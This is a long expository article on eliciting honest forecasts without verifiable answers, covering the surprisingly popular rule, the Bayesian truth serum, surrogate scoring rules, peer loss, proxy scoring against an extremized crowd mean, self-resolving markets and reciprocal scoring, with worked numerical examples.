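The gain was largest for state capitals, where errors fell by 48%. With the artworks, a majority can be wrong even when each person guesses sensibly. People know that expensive works are rare, so they guess low when they see an unfamiliar one, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high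 price from 50% to about 25%.

On general knowledge, errors fell by only 14%. The Mechanical Turk respondents predicted a split between 40% and 60% for four fifths of the questions, compared with about a fifth in the other studies. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer. Prelec and colleagues regard this as a safe way to fail, since people who find the prediction too hard will tend to guess 50% and bring the result closer to that of an ordinary vote.

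Other mistakes in the predictions are more harmful. Suppose 4% of respondents say that the Moon landings were faked, and respondents predicted on average that 3% would say so. The rule then selects "faked" as the correct answer. This can't happen if respondents reason as the theory assumes, but real people may well underestimate how many others hold a fringe belief. In this example, an error of one or two percentage points is enough to overturn a 96% majority.

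The rule also becomes unwieldy when there are many possible answers. For example, to rank five policies by how well they work, each respondent would have to predict how often people will choose each of the 120 possible rankings. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) takes up this problem and extends the method to rankings.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

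A respondent who wants a particular answer to win can cheat by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments, using Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. Respondents again give an answer and a prediction. Each earns one score for the accuracy of her prediction, and another for her answer:

log(actual share of people who gave that answer / predicted share).

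The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The score is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted, and negative if it is less common. With a large crowd and the Philadelphia figures in the table above, the answers would earn these scores.

| Her answer | Her score if Philadelphia is the capital | Her score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.11 | -0.19 |
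| "no" | -1.13 | 0.62 |

Someone who thinks Philadelphia is the capital is 67% sure of it. She expects to earn 0.01 by saying so and -0.55 by saying the opposite. Someone who thinks it isn't the capital is 83% sure, and expects to earn 0.32 by saying so and -0.14 by saying the opposite. Both expect to earn more by answering honestly, including the one who is wrong.

Because respondents supply predictions, the designer doesn't need to know the joint distribution of the signals, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method requires. The respondents must still know it. Liu and Chen add that the proof requires a large enough population, and that honesty is not the only equilibrium. Respondents also have to answer two questions instead of one.

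*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the scheme by asking participants which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers knew that any claim to recognize them was false. The scheme heavily penalized these claims, and participants who were paid by their scores made fewer of them. This is evidence that the payments encourage honesty about what people know, but it doesn't show that surprisingly popular answers to factual questions are correct.

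## Correcting for a peer's error rates

Suppose a designer uses the Brier score but replaces the true label with the answer of a peer whose error rates are e+ = 0.2 and e- = 0.1. A forecaster who believes 0.9 then does best to report 0.73. If the designer knows both error rates, he can change the payments so that her best report is 0.9 again. Liu and colleagues call the resulting formulas *surrogate scoring rules* and show how to estimate unknown error rates from the reports.

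### The corrected payments

Suppose she reports 0.9. Against the truth she would score 0.99 if Y = 1 and 0.19 if Y = 0. The designer sees only the peer's answer, so he has to choose two payments, a for when the peer says 1 and b for when he says 0. The peer says 1 for 80% of events that are true and 10% of events that are false. For her to earn the right amount on average in both cases, the payments must satisfy

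0.8a + 0.2b = 0.99 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.19.

The solution is a = 1.219 and b = 0.076. The higher score is above 1, the most she could get against the truth, because it makes up for the cases where the event is true but the peer says it isn't.

The same two equations can be solved for any strictly proper scoring rule S and any pair of error rates that don't add up to 1. She receives

- [(1 - e-)S(q,1) - e+ S(q,0)] / (1 - e+ - e-) if Z = 1;
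- [(1 - e+)S(q,0) - e- S(q,1)] / (1 - e+ - e-) if Z = 0.

To check the formulas, take the case Y = 1. The peer says 1 with probability 1 - e+ and 0 with probability e+, so her expected payment is (1 - e+) times the first line plus e+ times the second. The S(q,0) terms are -(1 - e+)e+ and +e+(1 - e+), which cancel. That leaves

S(q,1) × [(1 - e+)(1 - e-) - e+e-] / (1 - e+ - e-).

The expression in square brackets simplifies to 1 - e+ - e-, so her expected score is S(q,1). If Y = 0, the S(q,1) terms cancel in the same way and her expected score is S(q,0).

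She doesn't know Y, but for either value of Y her expected payment is what she would have earned against the truth, so she does best by reporting her honest belief. This holds only if the peer's errors are independent of what she saw. Otherwise, the error rates she expects him to have differ from those in the formula.

The correction also makes each forecaster's average score the same as it would be against the true labels. Without it, the forecaster who said 0.75 scored higher against this peer than the one who said 0.9, although the events had a 90% chance of happening.

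The formulas still work when e+ + e- is above 1. For example, if the peer is always wrong, the payment when he says 1 reduces to S(q,0).

Liu and colleagues took the formulas from machine learning, where Natarajan and others had used them in 2013 to train classifiers on mislabelled data. The formulas also work for questions with more than two answers if the designer knows how often the peer gives each answer for each possible true answer. For example, if a peer picks the right answer out of three half the time, and each wrong one a quarter of the time, the payment is three times the score for the answer he gives, minus the scores for the other two.

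The Brier score is for probabilities, so plain labels need a different S. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, suggest paying nothing for a wrong label and 1 divided by the label's prior probability for a right one. If 30% of sites are porn, a correct "porn" earns 3.33 and a correct "general audience" earns 1.43. A worker who knows only these base rates expects to earn 1 whichever label she gives. If she sees evidence that makes "porn" more likely than usual, she expects more than 1 for saying "porn" and less than 1 for saying "general audience". The designer can apply the same correction to these payments.

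### The cost in variance

The corrected score is right on average, but it is noisier. For a fixed report q, its variance is

Pr[Z = 1] × Pr[Z = 0] × (S(q,1) - S(q,0))² / (1 - e+ - e-)².

The numerator is the variance of the uncorrected score against the same peer, so the correction multiplies the variance by 1/(1 - e+ - e-)². This factor is about 2 for the peer with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1. It is 100 for a peer with error rates of 0.45 and 0.45, whose labels are barely better than coin flips.

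This matters most to a designer who wants to rank people. Suppose he compares the forecasters who say 0.9 and 0.75, using the same events and peer for both. Their true averages differ by 0.0225 points. The last column shows how many events he needs for the standard error of the difference to fall to half that gap.

| Reference | Payment for reporting 0.9 if the reference is 1 | Payment if it is 0 | Events needed |
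|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.99 | 0.19 | 64 |
| Peer with error rates 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.219 | 0.076 | 286 |
| Peer with error rates 0.45 and 0.45 | 4.59 | -3.41 | about 17,700 |

With the weak peer, the forecaster also has to accept a large loss nearly half the time for an honest and accurate report.

### Estimating the error rates from the reports

Most designers don't know their agents' error rates. Liu and colleagues work them out from how often the agents agree, which requires at least three agents per question.

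Return to the labelling job and suppose that 30% of the sites are porn and that the workers' error rates are 0.2 and 0.1, but that the company knows none of these numbers. It can still count how often one randomly chosen worker says "porn" (31% of sites), how often two both do (19.9%) and how often three all do (15.43%). Call these frequencies c₁, c₂ and c₃, and let p be the share of porn sites. Because the workers err independently,

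- c₁ = p(1 - e+) + (1 - p)e-
- c₂ = p(1 - e+)² + (1 - p)(e-)²
- c₃ = p(1 - e+)³ + (1 - p)(e-)³

These are three equations in three unknowns, and they have a solution in closed form.

1. Compute D = c₂ - c₁², the amount by which two workers agree on "porn" more often than chance. Here it is 0.1029.
2. Compute (c₃ - c₁c₂)/D = 0.9. This is the sum of 1 - e+ and e-.
3. Compute (c₁c₃ - c₂²)/D = 0.08. This is their product.
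4. Find the two numbers with that sum and product, which are 0.8 and 0.1. A worker says "porn" for 80% of the sites of one kind and 10% of the other.
5. Decide which kind is which. The company knows that most sites are suitable for a general audience, so it can rule out swapped labels and conclude that e+ = 0.2 and e- = 0.1.

Two workers per site would not be enough. If 40% of sites were porn, and workers missed about 30% of them and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest, c₁ and c₂ would be the same as before, and only c₃ would differ, at 13.9%. A fourth worker would add no information, because Liu and colleagues prove that the frequency of any larger unanimous group follows from the first three.

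When agents report probabilities, the designer first converts each report into a random label, so a report of 0.7 becomes a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. If agents differ in skill, Z comes from a randomly chosen peer, and the equations give the group's average error rates with a small bias that shrinks as the group grows.

Small samples are a bigger problem. In 100 sites, the company might find 31 that one worker calls porn, 20 that two workers both do, and either 15 or 16 that all three do. The equations give an e+ of 0.23 with 15 and 0.17 with 16. Someone who thinks a site has a 90% chance of being porn would do best to report 0.95 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. She has little chance of exploiting this, since she can't tell in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low, but her score is still wrong. According to Liu and colleagues, the sampling error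 shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions. It affects the score more when e+ + e- is close to 1, so weak peers require more data here too.

The more possible answers a question has, the more the designer has to estimate. Three possible answers already involve eight unknowns, and few forecasting projects have enough questions with the same number of possible answers to estimate them.

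### Honesty whatever the others do

The complete method runs as follows.

1. Give each question to at least three agents.
2. For each agent, choose one of her peers on that question at random and use his answer as Z.
3. Estimate e+ and e- from everyone's reports except hers.
4. Pay her according to the corrected formula, or pay nothing if the estimated e+ + e- is very close to 1.

The last rule prevents very large payments when the denominator is close to zero. It also deals with the case where all her peers give the same answer to everything, since the estimated error rates then add up to 1.

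Her reports don't affect Z or the estimated rates. Her peers don't have to be honest either, because a peer who lies consistently just has different error rates. Suppose the other workers put the label "general audience" on half of the sites they think are porn. Their e+ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and their e- falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The company estimates the new rates and puts them in the formula, and an honest worker's expected score is still the same as if she were scored against the true labels. The only drawback is that scores are noisier, because the variance factor rises from 2 to about 8.

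Liu and colleagues call the method *dominant uniform strategy truthful*. A strategy is "uniform" if the agent uses the same rule on every question to turn her belief into a report. The term means that, whatever uniform strategies the others use, honesty gives her at least as high an expected score as any other uniform strategy, and a strictly higher one if the average of the others' reports is informative. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium, where honesty is best only if the others are honest.

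The guarantee cannot cover every strategy the other workers might use. Liu and Chen's 2018 paper proves this by considering workers who treat each question separately. The others might report 1 on the first site, 0 on the second and so on, in a fixed pattern unrelated to the sites. A worker's pay for the first site would then depend only on the worker's report, not on what the worker saw there. A worker who saw porn and one who didn't would therefore have the same best report, so honesty can't be strictly best for both.

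Besides the usual assumptions of equal error rates, independent errors and knowing which answer is more common, uniform strategies require that each person behave the same way on every task. People could easily break this assumption. For example, a reviewer who is honest about most papers but marks down her rivals' work uses two strategies, so her error rates depend on whose paper she is reviewing.

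### How well the estimates hold up

Prelec and colleagues collected questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork. The answers are known, so Liu and Chen could compare estimated error rates with real ones for seven groups of respondents.

| Questions | True e+ and e- | Estimated e+ and e- | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, first group | 0.53, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
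| State capitals, second group | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| State capitals, third group | 0.49, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| General knowledge | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Skin lesions | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Artworks, first group | 0.26, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Artworks, second group | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The estimates are good for the capitals and for one group of artworks. They also show that both artwork groups were wrong more often than right about one of the two answers. But every error makes a group look more accurate than it was. One would expect this if some questions are harder than others, or if people share mistakes for other reasons.

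The general knowledge group is the most worrying case. Its true error rates add up to 0.94, so its answers carried almost no information about the truth. Correcting with the true rates would have multiplied the variance by about 280, but the estimated rates imply a factor of about 9, so a designer who relied on them would wrongly believe the reference was usable. The scores were furthest from the truth for the skin lesions, where the mean squared error in people's average Brier scores was 0.02, compared with 0.002 to 0.008 for the other groups.

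### Tests on 14 sets of forecasts

Liu and colleagues later ran a larger test on these seven datasets, four years of geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project (a large forecasting tournament), and three datasets from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (run by a US intelligence research agency). For everyone who had answered at least 15 questions, they calculated the average score against the truth and the average surrogate score, which uses only other people's forecasts in place of the truth. They repeated this for the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a score based on how well a forecaster ranks likely events above unlikely ones.

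If the theory held exactly, a plot of surrogate scores against true scores would have a slope of 1. The slopes, calculated from averages over groups of forecasters with similar true scores, were 0.74, 0.73 and 0.84, with intercepts close to zero. The scores are penalties, so a slope below 1 means the surrogate scores made forecasters look better than they were, by about 20% according to Liu and colleagues. This fits the overly optimistic error rates in the earlier test. Most forecasters had low penalties, and for them the slope was closer to 1, so the surrogate scores understated penalties most for the worst forecasters. Multiplying every score by 1.25 would remove much of the gap without changing the ranking or the incentives.

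The correlation between surrogate and true scores was above 0.8 on 9 of the 14 datasets, for all three scoring rules. Liu and colleagues ran four other methods on the same data. One scores each forecast against the crowd's average after pushing that average towards 0 or 1, and the other three reward statistical dependence between two agents' labels. All five methods had correlations above 0.5 on half of the datasets, but the surrogate scores had correlations above 0.8 and 0.9 on more datasets than any other method. Liu and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair comparison, since the other methods were designed for other purposes.

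Seven of the fourteen datasets are easy tests of the correction. In these seven, which come from the two forecasting projects, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions, so a designer could have ranked people fairly well by treating the majority answer as the truth. The other seven are a better test because the majority was right on only 58% to 76% of the questions.

The published results give the number of datasets at each level of correlation without naming them, so they don't show whether the five datasets with correlations of 0.8 or less all had weak majorities. At most seven of the nine successes can have had strong majorities, so the method passed 0.8 on at least two datasets with weak ones. Even if all five failures had weak majorities, the cause could be size instead, because the datasets with weak majorities are also the small ones. They have 20 to 51 people each, while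 the others have between 79 and about 3,100.

To test the effect of having less data, Liu and colleagues randomly removed people until each question had only four or five forecasts on average, and repeated this 100 times. The correlations fell for every method. Those for the surrogate scores still passed 0.5 on more than half of the datasets, which was true of no other method. But under the Brier and logarithmic scores, comparing forecasts with the crowd's adjusted average now gave correlations above 0.8 and above 0.9 on more datasets than the surrogate scores did. That method handles one question at a time and doesn't estimate error rates, so scarce data weakens its correlations less.

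Nobody paid these people by their surrogate scores, so the case for the incentives still rests on the proof.

### Using the scores to find good forecasters

In Liu and colleagues' test, 40% of the people in the top 10% by surrogate score were also in the true top 10% by Brier score, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Surrogate scores are therefore useful for deciding whose forecasts deserve more weight, but if prizes went to the top 10% by surrogate score, most would go to people outside the true top 10%.

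*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) uses peer-based scores to estimate each forecaster's expertise, then gives the apparent experts more weight in the combined forecast. Across 14 datasets of human forecasts, this method was consistently more accurate than a variety of existing ways to combine them.

*Replication Markets* describes a project that did use the scores for prizes. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted to know how likely the findings of about 3,000 social science papers were to replicate, but planned to test only about 250 of them, with results at least a year away. The project asked volunteers for forecasts in 30 batches a month and gave prizes to those with the best surrogate scores in each batch. Participation rose after the organizers began awarding the prizes. They concede that without the true outcomes they can't say much about whether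 they found the best forecasters. The combined forecasts, weighted by surrogate score, correlated strongly with prices in the project's prediction markets, but that is reassuring only if the markets were accurate.

Prizes for the highest scores also change the incentives. The proof assumes that people try to maximize their expected score, but someone who would finish in the middle by being honest may have a better chance of winning a prize if she reports more extreme probabilities.

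### Training a classifier without knowing the error rates

The three-worker method doesn't work with only one label per site, which is often all a company has when it buys labels to train a classifier. The company usually trains the classifier by choosing a *loss function*, a penalty for the difference between the classifier's output and the label, and adjusting the classifier to minimize the average penalty. If the labels contain errors, the classifier learns to reproduce some of them.

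Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, treat the classifier as an agent and the noisy label as its peer's report. Write f(x) for the classifier's output on site x, Z for the noisy label of that site, and ℓ for any ordinary loss function. Their *peer loss* is

ℓ(f(x), Z) - ℓ(f(x′), Z″),

where x′ is another site chosen at random and Z″ is the label of yet another. The first term penalizes the classifier for disagreeing with the label of the same site. The second gives back the penalty it would incur by comparing its output with the label of an unrelated site.

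Suppose half of the sites are porn, and the workers miss 40% of them but never mislabel a general-audience site. We use the simplest loss, which is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise.

| Classifier | Truly wrong | Disagrees with the site's label | Disagrees with an unrelated label | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "general audience" | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Is right on 75% of sites of each kind | 25% | 35% | 50% | -0.15 |

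Ordinary training would prefer the useless classifier, because it disagrees with fewer labels. The peer loss correctly prefers the other one.

To see why the noise cancels, consider the expected loss on a site whose true label is 1. It is (1 - e+)ℓ(f(x),1) + e+ ℓ(f(x),0), which can be rewritten as

(1 - e+ - e-)ℓ(f(x),1) + [e- ℓ(f(x),1) + e+ ℓ(f(x),0)].

On a site whose true label is 0, the expected loss is (1 - e+ - e-)ℓ(f(x),0) plus the same square bracket. Because the bracket doesn't depend on the true label, it has the same average when the output is paired with an unrelated label, and the subtraction removes it. The average peer loss on noisy labels is therefore exactly (1 - e+ - e-) times the average peer loss on correct labels. In the example, the second classifier's peer loss would be -0.25 on correct labels, so it is 0.6 × -0.25 = -0.15 on noisy ones. As long as e+ + e- is below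 1, the same classifier minimizes both, and the company doesn't need to know either rate to find it.

However, the classifier with the lowest peer loss does not always make the fewest mistakes. Liu and Guo show that minimizing the peer loss with correct labels minimizes the sum of the classifier's own two error rates, which is the same as minimizing mistakes only if the two classes are equally common. Suppose 10% of sites are porn. A classifier that misses 20% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest is wrong on 11% of all sites. Another that misses 40% and wrongly flags 2% is wrong on about 6%, but the first has the lower peer loss because its error rates add up to 0.30 instead of 0.42.

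Liu and Guo propose either balancing the data or multiplying the second term by a weight. The ideal weight depends on the error rates, which the method was meant to do without, so the company would have to know them or find a good weight by trial and error. Balancing is not simple either, because the company sees only the noisy labels. In the example where the two classes are equally common, 30% of the sites are labeled "porn". If the company discarded sites labeled general-audience until the two labels were equally common, about 64% of the remaining sites would actually be porn.

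The method still did well in experiments. Liu and Guo randomly flipped labels in ten standard datasets and trained small neural networks on them. On the Splice dataset, with error rates of 0.4 and 0.2 and balanced classes, the network trained with peer loss classified 90% of test cases correctly, compared with 71% for ordinary training and 83% for the corrected formula, which used the true error rates. Results on other datasets were more mixed. On the Image dataset, with the same error rates but without balancing the classes, peer loss reached 67% and the corrected formula 76%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, peer loss beat ordinary training by about one percentage point when 20% of the labels were wrong and by just under two when 40% were.

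The researchers added the errors themselves, so every example in a class was equally likely to be mislabelled, as the proof requires. But human labellers make more mistakes on blurred photographs than on clear ones. Liu and Guo leave such example-dependent errors to future work.

*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) reports that later researchers extended peer loss to ranking problems, and describes peer loss as the work closest to its own. The Bayes classifier makes the fewest possible mistakes. The paper's title is consistent with Liu and Guo's result, which guarantees that classifier only when the classes are balanced or the weight is right.

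Suppose, for example, that workers label 40% of the sites with a certain look "porn", and that for other kinds of site the share ranges from 10% to 60%. If workers miss 40% of porn sites and never mislabel other sites, two thirds of the sites with this look are porn, and the best classifier should flag them. If workers instead mislabel 10% of porn sites and 10% of other sites, only 37.5% of the sites with this look are porn, and the best classifier should not flag them. Both explanations fit all the labels, however many the company collects, if it has only one per site.

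## Using a better-informed peer as the reference

To correct for a peer's mistakes, the designer needs the peer's error rates, which usually have to be estimated from many similar questions. A designer with only one question can't do that, but he can still reward honesty by scoring forecasters against a probability that is right on average, even if it is often far off in individual cases.

### References that are right on average

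Suppose an event has true probability θ, and the reference report Z is a probability instead of a yes or no. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, call Z *unbiased* if its expected value is θ. They prove that the Brier score against Z is strictly proper if and only if Z is unbiased.

To see why an unbiased reference works, split the gap between her report and the reference, q - Z, into q - θ and θ - Z. Squaring the sum gives (q - θ)², (θ - Z)² and a cross term, 2(q - θ)(θ - Z), which averages zero because Z averages θ. Her expected score is therefore

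1 - (q - θ)² - Var(Z).

Against the true outcome it would be

1 - (q - θ)² - θ(1 - θ).

Her report affects only the (q - θ)² term, which is the same whether she is scored against the outcome or Z. Replacing the outcome with Z adds θ(1 - θ) - Var(Z) to her expected score whatever she reports, so the same report is still best. It adds the same amount to everyone else's expected score on that question, so the better forecaster still scores higher on average.

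Take a forecaster who believes 0.6 and faces a reference that is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3.

| Her report | Score if the reference is 0.9 | Score if it is 0.3 | Expected score | Expected score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Exaggerating lowers her expected score by 0.04 points whether she is scored against the peer's prediction or the outcome. Her score varies less when the peer's prediction is the reference. A report of 0.8 then earns 0.99 or 0.75, compared with 0.96 or 0.36 against the outcome. Correcting for error rates makes scores vary more.

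### Forecasters who know more

A peer who knows everything a forecaster knows and more can provide unbiased references if he is *calibrated*, meaning that 90% of the events he considers 90% likely happen. Suppose she gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.6. After looking further into each one, he gives 0.9 to 50 of them and 0.3 to the rest. Then 45 of the first 50 happen and 15 of the others, for a total of 60, as she expected. If he had given 0.9 to 80 of them and 0.3 to 20, 78 would have happened, and her 0.6 would have been too low even given what she knew. If both are calibrated, his forecasts for these events must average 0.6, although she can't predict whether his forecast for any one event will be higher or lower than hers.

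If he hasn't seen her evidence, her best report may differ from what she believes, even if he is the better expert. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, she has evidence that is right 80% of the time, and he has separate evidence that is right 90% of the time. Her evidence points to yes, so she believes 0.8. If he never sees it, he will say 0.9 when his own evidence points to yes and 0.1 when it points to no. She thinks there is a 74% chance that it points to yes, so she expects his forecast to average 0.69, and her best report is 0.69. If he does see her evidence, he will say 0.97 when his own agrees with it and 0.31 when it doesn't. She expects these forecasts to average exactly 0.8, so her best report is what she believes.

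A reference who can't see her evidence can make up for it by having plenty of his own. If he has one independent piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time, she expects his forecast to average 0.61. With five such pieces she expects 0.74, and with ten she expects 0.78. By then he nearly knows the answer, so the chance that he forecasts close to 1 is nearly the chance that the answer is yes.

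### The crowd's average as a reference

Witkowski and colleagues built their reference from the forecasts themselves. They took the average forecast on each question, m, and moved it away from 0.5 with the formula

m² / (m² + (1 - m)²),

which turns 0.7 into 0.84. They call the result the *extremized mean*. It is the method that held up well on scarce data when Liu and colleagues compared it with surrogate scores.

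An average needs this adjustment because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a coin's chance of landing heads is either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. Two forecasters each flip it once in private and then predict the next public flip. If both see heads, each says 0.68, and so does their average. Someone who had seen both flips would say 0.76, which the formula would give with an exponent of about 1.56 instead of 2. If the two had watched the same flip, 0.68 would already be right and any adjustment would make it worse. The best exponent therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which the designer can't observe. Witkowski and colleagues used 2 because it had worked best in earlier seasons of the same tournament.

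The researchers tested the method on a year of geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which 426 people made 5,728 forecasts on 98 questions. They aimed to find the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, the researchers drew 30 questions and scored both people against the outcomes to pick a winner. Then they drew up to 30 other questions, picked a winner using only the extremized mean, and checked whether the two winners matched.

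With 30 questions in each set, the winners matched 65% of the time, compared with 71% when outcomes were used for both sets. These figures understate how often each method is right, because 30 outcomes don't reliably identify the better forecaster either. Witkowski and colleagues estimate that outcomes pick the better forecaster 82% of the time and the extremized mean does so 73% of the time, although their calculation treats all pairs as equally hard to tell apart.

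With four questions or fewer, the extremized mean did slightly better than the outcomes. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.9. The overconfident forecaster scores better against a single outcome 70% of the time, whereas the 0.7 forecaster scores better against any reference below 0.8. As the number of questions grew, however, agreement levelled off below the level reached with outcomes, which suggests the reference is somewhat biased.

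The extremized mean can also score forecasts on questions that are still open. When Witkowski and colleagues used it to score forecasts on the 30 questions that decided the winner, they identified that winner 71% of the time, as often as they did using outcomes from 30 other questions. An organizer can therefore give better forecasters more weight without waiting for results.

These forecasters were not paid according to how closely they agreed with the crowd. Witkowski and colleagues expect that few people would know the bias well enough to exploit it, but they concede that building the reference from participants' own forecasts allows dishonest equilibria, as other peer prediction methods do.

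### Markets that settle themselves

A crowd's average may leave out some of what a forecaster knows, but a peer who has seen her report can include it in his own forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market around this idea in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. An equivalent design lets each person replace the market's current forecast with her own and pays her for the improvement once the outcome is known. Their market uses this second design but measures improvement against the last forecast instead of the outcome.

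1. The market opens with a forecast, such as 0.5.
2. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and reports a probability, q.
3. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
4. When it closes, the last forecast becomes the reference, Z.
5. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives Z × log(q / previous forecast) + (1 - Z) × log((1 - q) / (1 - previous forecast)).

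The formula averages the improvement in her logarithmic score as if the event had probability Z. Suppose she raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. If the last forecast is 0.9, she earns 0.25, and if it is 0.4, she loses 0.17. Srinivasan and colleagues call this a *cross-entropy* payment. Her expected payment depends on Z only through its average, so an unbiased reference works here too, and in this case it gives exactly the same expected payment as the true outcome would.

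Closing the market at random keeps people from knowing whether they are among the last few, who earn the same whatever they report. If the designer wants to score 40 people on average and pay the last ten a flat fee, he closes the market with 2% probability after each report. Each person who reports then has an 82% chance of being scored.

The last forecaster knows everything an earlier forecaster knows only if he can work out her evidence from her report. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore assume the following.

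- People are rational, don't mind risk, and start from the same prior, and all of them know this.
- Different evidence always leads to a different belief, so a report reveals the evidence behind it.
- People's evidence is conditionally independent.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is conclusive.

They point out that only the last item adds to the usual assumptions about ordinary prediction markets. The third is still demanding, since forecasters who have all read the same newspaper article don't satisfy it.

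### Why swaying the last forecaster doesn't pay

A forecaster can influence the reference that determines her pay, because the last forecaster sees her report and believes it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market opens at 0.5 and a forecaster's evidence leads her to believe either 0.49 or 0.99. Suppose she believes 0.49, and the next forecaster is the last and has almost no evidence of his own. If she reports 0.49, he reports roughly the same, and she earns almost nothing because she barely changed the forecast. If she reports 0.99, he reports about 0.99 too, and she earns 0.64.

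She can't influence what later forecasters see for themselves, though. Suppose that each has independent evidence that is right 80% of the time.

| Forecasters after her | Average last forecast if she says 0.99 | Her expected payment for saying 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.82 | -0.16 |
| 10 | 0.58 | -1.26 |

An honest report of 0.49 earns about zero in every row, so she no longer gains by lying once there are four people after her. This is why the last few people receive a flat fee, so that the market only scores someone against a forecaster who is far enough away. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that any such market has a distance at which honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that if she expects the others to report honestly and to believe the reports they see, she loses by doing anything else.

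The distance depends mostly on how good the least informative evidence is. By the measure in the paper's proof, about 44 people whose evidence is right 55% of the time are together as informative as one person whose evidence is right 80% of the time. The designer has to judge the quality of the evidence in advance to avoid setting aside too few people at the end to receive a flat fee.

There are other equilibria, including one in which everyone repeats the opening forecast whatever they know. Nobody gains by deviating, but everyone earns zero because nobody improves on the previous forecast. The fixed reference also matters, because if the market instead scored each person against whoever reported the same even number of places after them, people could alternate between reporting 0 and 1. Each report would contradict the one before it and match its reference perfectly, earning an infinite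 payment.

Srinivasan and colleagues left tests with real people for later work. Lehmann considers the name misleading because the design is sequential peer prediction and not really a market.

### Traders who care about the price

All of this assumes that people want to earn as much as they can. Someone who wants a policy to look effective may care more about the published forecast than about her payment. In an ordinary market she loses money to anyone who bets on the truth, because the outcome eventually determines the payout. If a market instead pays out at its own final price, a trader who pushes the price to 0.9 and keeps it there makes the contract worth 0.9. Others will bet against her only if they expect the price to fall before the market closes.

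Random closing and a flat fee for the last few forecasters reduce the problem but don't remove it. If five of fifty forecasters want a high number, the chance that one of them is last is about 10%. An honest forecaster who knows this should also adjust her report. If she expects an honest last forecast to average 0.6 and a manipulator to report 1, her best report is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64.

Some evidence suggests that even the simpler markets work when traders have no such motive. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders should adopt a convention of betting as if the true answer would settle the market, because the question itself is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. They call this the "face value" hypothesis, and people in their laboratory experiment traded in much the same way as in an ordinary market. Ahlstrom-Vij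 (2020), in a paper also called *Self-resolving information markets*, ran a second experiment comparing pairs of markets that differed only in how they were settled. Prices within these pairs moved together significantly more than prices in randomly paired markets, and the two kinds of market had practically the same average accuracy.

Lehmann is not persuaded, and describes a market that pays out at its own price as a "bubble without a fundamental value". He also discusses a market on whether published studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. Its organizers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. Lehmann notes that the market's accuracy isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders thought the real results would decide their pay. Ahlstrom-Vij's experiments avoid that problem. But the face value hypothesis concerns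 traders who look for something to coordinate on, so it doesn't cover those who instead want a particular price.

### Predicting another team's forecast

Karger and colleagues devised *reciprocal scoring* for questions like the effect of a mask mandate. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who thinks the other team is careful and accurate should expect its median to be close to her own best guess at the truth.

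Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too, because no other answer can win.

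This argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize, but the version Karger and colleagues recommend in practice pays people according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If eleven members of that team say 100 million and Anna says 500 million, the median is still 100 million, and a forecaster who guesses 100 million after a quick search gets the best possible score.

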